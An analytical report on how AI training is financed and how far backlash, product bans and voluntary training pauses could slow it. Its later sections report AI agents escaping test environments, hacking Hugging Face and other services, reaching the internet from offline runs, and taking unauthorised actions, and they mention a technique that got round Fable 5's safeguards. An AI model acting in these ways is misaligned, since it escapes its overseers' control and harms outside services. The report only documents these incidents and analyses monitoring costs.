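| European crop trials | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Fell by almost four-fifths |
| Geoengineering papers | Very cheap | No | No | No | Rare until 2006, then grew fast |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Fairly cheap | Often | Yes | No | Mostly stopped |
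| Recombinant DNA | State, fairly cheap | Not at first | No | No | Paused, then resumed |

Research has survived best when it was cheap or government-funded, needed no public permit, was hard for outsiders to see, and did not depend on sales. Research on naval reactors met all these conditions, as did the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Heninger notes continued after the Soviet Union had signed treaties against it.

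Research can stop if it fails on just one or two of these points. Outdoor geoengineering research was fairly cheap and didn't depend on sales, but opponents could find the site and put pressure on whoever controlled it. Company crop laboratories were much harder to obstruct, but firms cut projects there once they expected no European customers.

Geoengineering met every condition before 2006, but scientists still wrote hardly any papers on it. Researchers must also be willing to do the work, and colleagues' disapproval can discourage them more effectively than a law. The conditions are drawn from the same few cases they explain, so they are a checklist rather than a tested theory.

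Cost makes AI training more vulnerable to public backlash. Experiments on small models are cheap, but frontier training runs are very expensive, and private companies pay for most of them. Permits are less of a weakness, because a company in the United States or the EU can generally start a training run without government permission, though it may need planning consent and a power connection for the data centre.

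Heninger thinks regulators could track the large quantities of hardware that leading models require, while Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Both can be right, because protesters can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. A backlash could therefore obstruct new construction much more easily than it could single out training runs in existing data centres.

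Most AI researchers are willing to continue, though a serious accident could change some of their minds. But its dependence on sales makes AI training look more like the company crop laboratories than the naval reactor programme. Seed companies could move their research to countries where farmers were still buying. An AI developer that lost customers in all its main markets would need investors or a government to replace the lost revenue.

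## How AI training is paid for, and what lost sales would do to it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quickly came to depend on its customers. It published its accounts for the first time in October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies file before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Customers therefore covered about 36% of its costs, and investors paid for the rest. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 14 times higher and covered about 96% of costs.

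OpenAI's accounts are not public in the same way. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives 2025 figures that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The table compares them with Anthropic's, including third-quarter results from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue, $bn | Operating costs, $bn | Covered by revenue |
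|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 97% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was not money spent. Investors had given it loans that they could convert into shares, and accounting rules require the company to record a loss when those shares become more valuable.

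A backlash in early 2025 would have cost Anthropic a fairly small income, and its training could have continued if investors had stayed patient. By late 2026 the same backlash would have removed nearly all the money coming in. The loss could also have been fast. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

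### From customers to chips

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. Someone has to pay for the buildings and machines before any rent comes in. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies would then need savings or loans to keep building at that rate.

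Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, and both resell Claude to their own customers. If Claude stopped selling, they would lose resale income, their shares in Anthropic would fall in value, and Anthropic, one of their largest computing customers, might struggle to pay its bills. The companies best placed to rescue Anthropic would therefore lose money for the same reason it needed rescuing.

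AI companies often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much customers will want, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic buys it 12–18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Chips would therefore keep arriving for a year or more after sales fell, much as American nuclear reactors kept opening long after utilities stopped ordering them.

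### Borrowing against future sales

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, at a time when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study published in August, traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The arrangement has four steps:

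1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, and buys the chips.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

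Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centre projects. A company called Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Interest rates on the chip debt give some idea of how lenders see the risk. The largest group of lenders, with $24 billion at stake and Broadcom's support, receives 5.75%, while those who lent $4.5 billion without that support receive 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the difference of 2.75 percentage points as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment.

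Epoch concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Lenders were willing to bet on future sales, since they arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. But sales were already growing about tenfold a year, so their willingness to lend then is poor evidence of what they would do after an accident, when customers were leaving and governments were writing new rules.

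The debt would also protect training for a while, because lenders have already agreed to the terms. They release the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. A default would interrupt Anthropic's training, but Broadcom could keep the chips running or sell them to another developer.

### What the chips do

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. It runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it decides to divide them, but Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the filing.

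| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |

AI developers spend most of their research computing budgets on experiments, generating training data, and models that are never released, and only a minority on the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

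They took the Chinese companies' total research computing from share-sale documents and estimated the cost of each final run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu usually assume chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips achieve 25% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across the ranges they use for ordinary training, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one poorly documented model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's training cost. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%.

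Because final runs take so little of the budget, a laboratory that lost income could protect them by cutting experiments. If its research budget stopped growing and it raised the final run's share from 10% to 50%, training compute would rise fivefold, which is a year of growth at the recent rate. Spending the entire budget on the final run would allow about 17 months of growth in total, after which the laboratory would have no more research money to move. Anyone tracking only training compute would see the trend continue during those months, even though the laboratory had cut the experiments it needed to improve its next model.

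### Investing in steps

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would not pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once, even if they believed that larger models would be worth it. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had already cost nearly $10 billion. A thousand times that would be around $10 trillion, and nobody knows what the return would be. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one.

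Each round also takes longer than the last. Epoch estimates the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, based on what a developer must buy or build at each scale.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
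| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times, though a later passage in the same article implies eight months. Epoch applied the one-year figure to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

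Spending has not slowed as this argument suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Some of this capacity was probably ordered before lead times could matter much, so the forecast slowdown may still come. Epoch AI also gave reasons to doubt the forecast at the time. Better tests of AI models might give investors the information they would otherwise get from sales, and determined builders can move much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

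The case study of Anthropic's debt supports the argument about steps better than the argument about delay. Lenders committed money ahead of sales, but they did so in stages, with chips as security and a larger company sharing the risk, and they still wanted an end customer.

AI training depends on deployment much more than reactor research depended on reactor sales. When American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s, the cancellations did not directly reduce funding for the government laboratories, which came from Congress. An AI developer pays for research and products out of one budget and runs both on the same chips. If its customers left, it would lose the income from current models and the evidence it needs to persuade investors to pay for the next ones. It would probably cut research within a few years, once the cash and the existing contracts ran out.

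### If spending stopped growing

If a backlash stopped spending on AI chips from growing but did not reduce it, the world's stock of computing would still grow, because companies would keep buying chips each year. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the computing capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The stock had tripled during the year, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million were new. Epoch also says that chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year.

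If spending stayed at its 2025 level, companies would buy 13.3 × 1.3 = 17.3 million in the first year, and the stock would reach 37.3 million. The table continues this calculation, which ignores retired chips. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, since spending rose steeply in 2026.

| Years of flat spending | Bought that year, millions | Stock, millions | Growth in stock | Stock if tripling had continued, millions |
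|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.0× | 20 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 37.3 | 1.9× | 60 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 59.9 | 1.6× | 180 |
| 3 | 29.3 | 89.2 | 1.5× | 540 |

After two years of flat spending, the stock would be as large as it would have been after one year of tripling. The gap would keep widening, so flat spending would slow growth rather than delay it by a fixed time. Annual growth would fall towards 30% as the old stock became much larger than each year's purchases. If chips improved by 49% a year, Epoch's higher estimate, the stock would grow 2.0 times in the first year and 1.7 times in the second.

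Even if spending fell by half and stayed there, the stock of computing power would still grow about 1.4-fold in each of the first two years. Developers would keep the chips they already had, so computing power would stop growing only if purchases nearly ceased.

These figures cover the whole world, and one laboratory could do much better or worse. The stock of 20 million chips also includes some not yet installed. Epoch thinks about 16 million were running at the end of 2025.

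### What could replace lost sales

Cash is the most immediate protection against lost sales. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion in total, so it still holds most of that money. Its computing bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, and at that rate the reserve would cover a little over three years of computing.

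But Anthropic has promised to spend far more. Its commitments for computing and infrastructure came to about $895 billion by November, of which it expects to incur $447.5 billion before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Paying that sum evenly would take roughly $105 billion a year and use up the reserve in about 15 months. Payments will probably start lower and rise, so the reserve would last somewhat longer.

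Anthropic could cancel some of these contracts. From 2027, it can end a deal to rent computing from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, with 90 days' notice. But Reuters found that about 80% of the spending in an earlier, confidential version of the filing could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That version had a smaller total, at least $518 billion over a decade, so the share may have changed.

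Under strict contracts, Anthropic would have to pay for its chips even if it lost sales. For the first year or two, that would give it a reason to keep training on them, but later the payments could bankrupt it. A share sale could raise as much as $100 billion, enough to cover about another year at $105 billion, though a company is least able to sell shares when its customers are leaving.

Governments kept research going in several of the historical cases, but they spent far less than AI companies do now. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly as much on computing each month as China budgeted for its entire 12-year programme on genetically modified crops. At that rate it would spend almost $40 billion a year, about 20 times what the US Energy Department gave the Navy's reactor programme, and OpenAI planned to spend more. A government could pay such sums if it saw AI as a matter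 of national security, but it would have to do so while voters were demanding restrictions on the companies it was funding.

Frontier laboratories could also take over chips that others now use. The five laboratories with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Smaller developers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media used much of the rest. Such transfers can happen quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. A general fall in demand might even help a laboratory with cash, because chip rental prices, which rose about 30% in 2026, would probably drop.

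That reserve of other people's chips is shrinking even without a backlash. In a scenario from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of the total, and their computing power could then grow no faster than chip production.

### Training or inference when chips are scarce

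If chips became scarce, developers would have to choose between training new models and serving existing ones, and analysts disagree about which they would favour. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even if that total grew more slowly.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect the reverse. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each pays for ever larger models because it fears that the other will. If opposition to data centres limited the supply of computing, training would become more expensive, and each company would have less reason to fear that its rival was about to pull ahead. Both could then spend less on training and use their chips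 for inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case". MacCarthy and Klaus argue that existing models are good enough for most businesses, and cite as evidence that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

Anthropic's record so far fits Epoch's view better. The company says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and Axios reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Yet the share of computing that went to serving customers fell from 44% to 27% in a year, and most of Anthropic's chips went to research. It could afford this because investors were generous and each dollar of computing was bringing in far more revenue than before. MacCarthy and Klaus are writing about a tighter market, and their opinion piece has no data on how developers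 respond to shortages.

Both sides are discussing a shortage of chips, but a product backlash would create a shortage of customers, which changes the choice. If customers left and investors stayed, the company could train on the chips it no longer needed for inference, but the gain would be small. If Anthropic had stopped serving all customers in the first half of 2026, the computing power available for training and research would have risen by about half, equivalent to three months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

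Investors could also lose confidence while customers stayed. MacCarthy and Klaus blame the November 2026 fall in technology shares mostly on this, citing an estimate from the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. In that case, a developer short of money would move chips from research to inference. The switch would be profitable for Anthropic, which keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers and has had more demand than it can meet. Nearly all of the lost funding would come out of training, and the company could remain profitable without training new models for as long as its current ones sold.

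Funding for AI training would be most at risk if customers and investors left at the same time. That seems the most likely combination after a serious accident, because investors base their valuations on future sales to the same customers.

### Leicht's argument about fast progress

Anton Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that rapid progress in AI creates its own brakes. A homeostatic system, such as the human body holding its temperature, pushes back harder the further it moves from its usual state. He expects three kinds of resistance:

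- Developers that grow very fast have to hire people for sales, legal work and customer support, and large organisations of that kind tend to be worse at invention.
- Better models attract more users, who take up chips that the company had meant for research. Companies order chips years ahead, so supply can't catch up in time.
- Sudden change frightens people. Weavers rioted when machines quickly replaced them, Leicht argues, while farm work disappeared slowly enough for most workers to adapt.

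Leicht thinks that developers who stopped selling AI could not keep improving it in private for long. Each generation of models needs a larger investment, soon a sizeable part of a major country's economy, and nobody will provide that without seeing the technology work at scale. He does not think a government takeover would remove the problem either. A state that valued AI enough to pay for it would want to use it, starting with its armed forces, and would face the same choice between training and inference.

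His prediction about chips has not matched what happened at Anthropic, where use grew enormously and research still took a larger share of computing. But demand for tokens does seem to be outgrowing the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand has been growing roughly tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. Anthropic relieved some of this pressure by spending $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, which was the main reason it returned to an operating loss.

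Leicht admits that AI systems could overcome the constraints he describes by speeding up their own development, although he doubts they will. A laboratory whose models did much of its research might need fewer staff and less patience from investors, but it would still need chips and someone to pay for them.

### What slower growth would do to capabilities

Forecasts of the effect on AI capabilities are mostly qualitative. Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing to slow progress, because researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer ways to improve their models, but it does not estimate by how much. MacCarthy and Klaus think slower progress would matter little, since businesses are still learning to use the models they have. They are judging by usefulness to current customers, which could stay high even if the most advanced models stopped improving.

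Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that there was no reason to expect progress to stop if growth in computing at the leading laboratories slowed around 2029. Chips would keep improving, the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, and companies could train new models with a fixed amount of computing. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones quickly.

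Those savings partly come from the experiments that a laboratory short of money would cut first. Cutting them might also affect smaller developers. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost, though their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are too uncertain to confirm that either company saved much this way. If the leaders stopped experimenting, followers could catch up but would then have less to copy.

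## AI products withheld and training runs paused, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and AI companies took several products off the market or delayed their release, and companies paused some of their training at least three times. Most of these halts lasted a few weeks. The table lists the best documented ones.

| Date | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
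| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | ChatGPT in Italy | ChatGPT elsewhere; training | About 4 weeks |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Release of a downloadable model | Other products; training | About 3 weeks |
| June 2026 | US government | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older Claude models; training | 19 days |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Sales; other training | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
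| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks; some security tests | Sales; most other training | Several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Sales; work on lesser models | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models; reportedly, work on its base model | Open-ended |

### Products withdrawn or delayed

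At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Although the authority objected partly to training, OpenAI lost only one national market for a month.

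Companies have also delayed products on their own initiative. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a publicly downloadable model, according to the Greek news report *Techcrunch*, from Liberal.gr. He wanted more safety tests first because the release would be irreversible. OpenAI released the model in early August.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was the most serious product halt, because a government imposed it on a leading company's newest model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of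 Fable 5's safeguards against being used for hacking.

The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

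Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), the company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". To get the controls lifted, it trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

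The order concerned a product, but it also affected research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so they lost a tool they could have used in their work. American employees could legally have kept using the tool. The order did not prevent Anthropic from training other models.

The suspension also did not visibly hurt sales. Anthropic earned more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. A ban on every Claude model might have affected sales very differently.

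The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, according to Sobhan. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

OpenAI reportedly kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further training. A base model comes from the long first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up the sales it expected from that version but kept much of the computation it had paid for. Utilities can rarely reuse as much of a half-built reactor after abandoning it.

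### Training paused while products stayed on sale

The training pauses of 2026 mostly concerned reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A model attempts tasks, and software scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers increasingly use this method to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. A training run can therefore involve many agents taking real actions on computers.

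*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a computing service that training relied on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

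On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested smaller ones. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September.

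In July, OpenAI's restrictions affected its whole research environment, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions specifically for Astra, because early evidence suggested the model might be exceptionally capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

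Those percentages make it possible to work out how large each group was. If A is the computing that Astra-class models had before the new restrictions and O is what the others had, then:

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the computing in the work that OpenAI analysed. The total fell by only about 2%:

(0.592 × A − 0.172 × O) ÷ (A + O) ≈ 0.02

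The figures cover a single week, and Astra's computing had already fallen in July. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, since researchers with idle chips would look for other uses for them. Restrictions on a single model seem to move computing elsewhere, but restrictions on an environment that all the models share can reduce the total. A government that banned one named model after an accident might therefore have little effect on total training.

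Anthropic also paused some work after its agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It also halted outside tests of those models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, but Anthropic's figures don't show how much computing the pause affected or whether the company used that computing for other work.

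OpenAI's second pause began in September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached the public internet during a training run and consulted a chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

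Reports differ on when and why the second pause began. IANS, which quotes OpenAI's incident report, dates the agent's escape to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, connects the pause with a review of incidents involving government websites over the summer, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, a few hours before it announced the pause.

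The pause almost certainly began on 20 September. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date of 2 September would make the pause 29 days long, so its copy probably dropped the zero from "20". The government-website incidents were real, but OpenAI attributed the pause to the September escape in its report.

The wider pause may also have been shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. If it decided to stop the others as late as 25 September, they were idle for about six days. Customers could use OpenAI's products throughout. The company's statement about resuming work refers to training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models.

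### The cost in training compute

Under the delay formula, an 11-day halt at fivefold annual growth costs about 5% of the level of training compute:

5^(11 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.05

That assumes a complete stop, with every later run starting 11 days late. On the same assumption, the two-week pause in July and August would mean a loss of about 6%, and the two pauses together a loss of about 10%.

Even those small estimates probably overstate the loss. The pauses did not cover all of OpenAI's training, and in August its researchers moved most of the computing they could no longer use for Astra to other models. OpenAI may also have recovered some of the loss through hardware overhang, since its suppliers did not have to stop. In any case, a 5% loss is far too small to show up in outside estimates of training compute.

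The delay to OpenAI's largest run could matter more, because frontier training compute is measured by the largest runs. If OpenAI would otherwise have started the run on 20 July, the hold lasted 39 days and reduced frontier training compute by up to 16%. But OpenAI has not given the planned start date, and it could have used the chips for other work in the meantime.

Security measures that remained after the pauses may have cost more than the pauses themselves. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs extra computing equal to about 20% of the inference it watches. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before the software can score it. If all of OpenAI's computing carried that overhead, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work:

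1 − 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.17

At fivefold annual growth, a 20% monitoring overhead would set progress back by about six weeks. The actual loss would be smaller, since the overhead applies only to monitored inference. If the overhead stayed at 20%, it would delay progress without lowering the growth rate, because monitoring would take a constant share of a growing total. If stronger models needed an ever larger share for monitoring, the growth rate would fall too.

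### Voluntary pauses and imposed ones

None of the incidents behind these halts caused mass casualties. Altman said in late September that the attack on Hugging Face was still "the most severe event we've seen", according to the Los Angeles Times. Many people may never have noticed it, and nothing suggests that customers or investors abandoned AI companies in large numbers afterwards.

Companies also made five of the seven halts in the table voluntarily. They were under political pressure to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slower pace. But a company that pauses voluntarily decides which work to stop, what to do with its chips and when to start again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders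 could reasonably have thought training was still paused.

An official moratorium would be harder to end, because a government might demand independent checks before training restarted, while OpenAI could restart once it was satisfied with its own repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when the resumption of training became public, The Straits Times reports.

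The voluntary pauses show that a frontier laboratory can stop its most advanced training and restart it within two weeks. A short pause is therefore feasible, and it is harder for a company to argue that stopping would do irreparable technical harm. The pauses can't show how long an imposed halt would last or whether investors would keep paying for training during one. They also can't show how much computing a company would move to other work if the law stopped all large training runs, since OpenAI was free to use its chips on other models.

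The Fable 5 order is better evidence of what a government could do. US officials acted three days after the model's release, without waiting for an accident, and Anthropic complied immediately. But the same government has been reluctant to slow AI in general. In September, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. An order against one product over national security is weak evidence of how he would treat the whole industry.

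During the training pauses, research stopped while products stayed on sale, the reverse of what happened with reactors and modified crops, because the incidents occurred in training and testing. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous, and not every training run that used tools. If a serious accident also began inside a laboratory, people might first demand a halt to research, and the company could keep selling older models to pay for the halt.

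### Internal use of withheld models

A company can use a model it never sells to help build the next one. To test an idea for improving a model, a researcher has to write code, run the experiment, find mistakes and study the results before adding the idea to a larger training run. Agents can do parts of this work, and several can work on different experiments at once. The work does not require customers, so a product ban would not affect it unless the ban also covered employees, as the Fable 5 order did.

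OpenAI published figures on its internal use of AI in September 2026. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation by agent use was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at customer prices. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the human staff worked. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

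The workday figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it comes to about 25 hours of agent time for each human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock per researcher at work. An hour of agent time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's work. OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

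People still do much of the work. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. OpenAI says researchers still choose which ideas to pursue, and it expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agent use might suggest.

A simple formula explains why. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by:

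1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Making half the work ten times faster would make the whole process 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did that half instantly, research would only go twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published an estimate of its overall speed-up.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because a short change can matter more than thousands of routine lines.

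Neither company's totals measure how much faster research goes with an unreleased model than with one already on sale. If the difference is small, withholding the newest model from employees would slow research only slightly. The difference could become much larger if new models took over tasks that older ones couldn't do, such as choosing which experiments to run.

Internal use is also fairly cheap compared with training. If 1,000 researchers at a laboratory each used $2,000 worth of inference a day, 250 days a year, the total would be $500 million at customer prices. That is about 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. A company that lost its customers could probably keep its agents running, but it would struggle to pay for all the experiments those agents made possible.

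Companies have sometimes stopped internal use too. OpenAI did so in both of its 2026 pauses, at least for agents that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a separate case, in which employees were trying out a model trained to work on problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access to it. The company gave staff limited access again after building new tests, improving the model's training and adding closer monitoring.

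## Opposition to data centres and its effect on computing capacity

American towns blocked many data centres in 2026, before any serious AI accident. This opposition could affect research more directly than earlier backlashes did. Nuclear laboratories and crop greenhouses stayed open when reactor orders and crop approvals stopped. But AI developers train models in the same data centres they use to serve customers, so a town that refuses a data centre also takes away computing power that research might have used.

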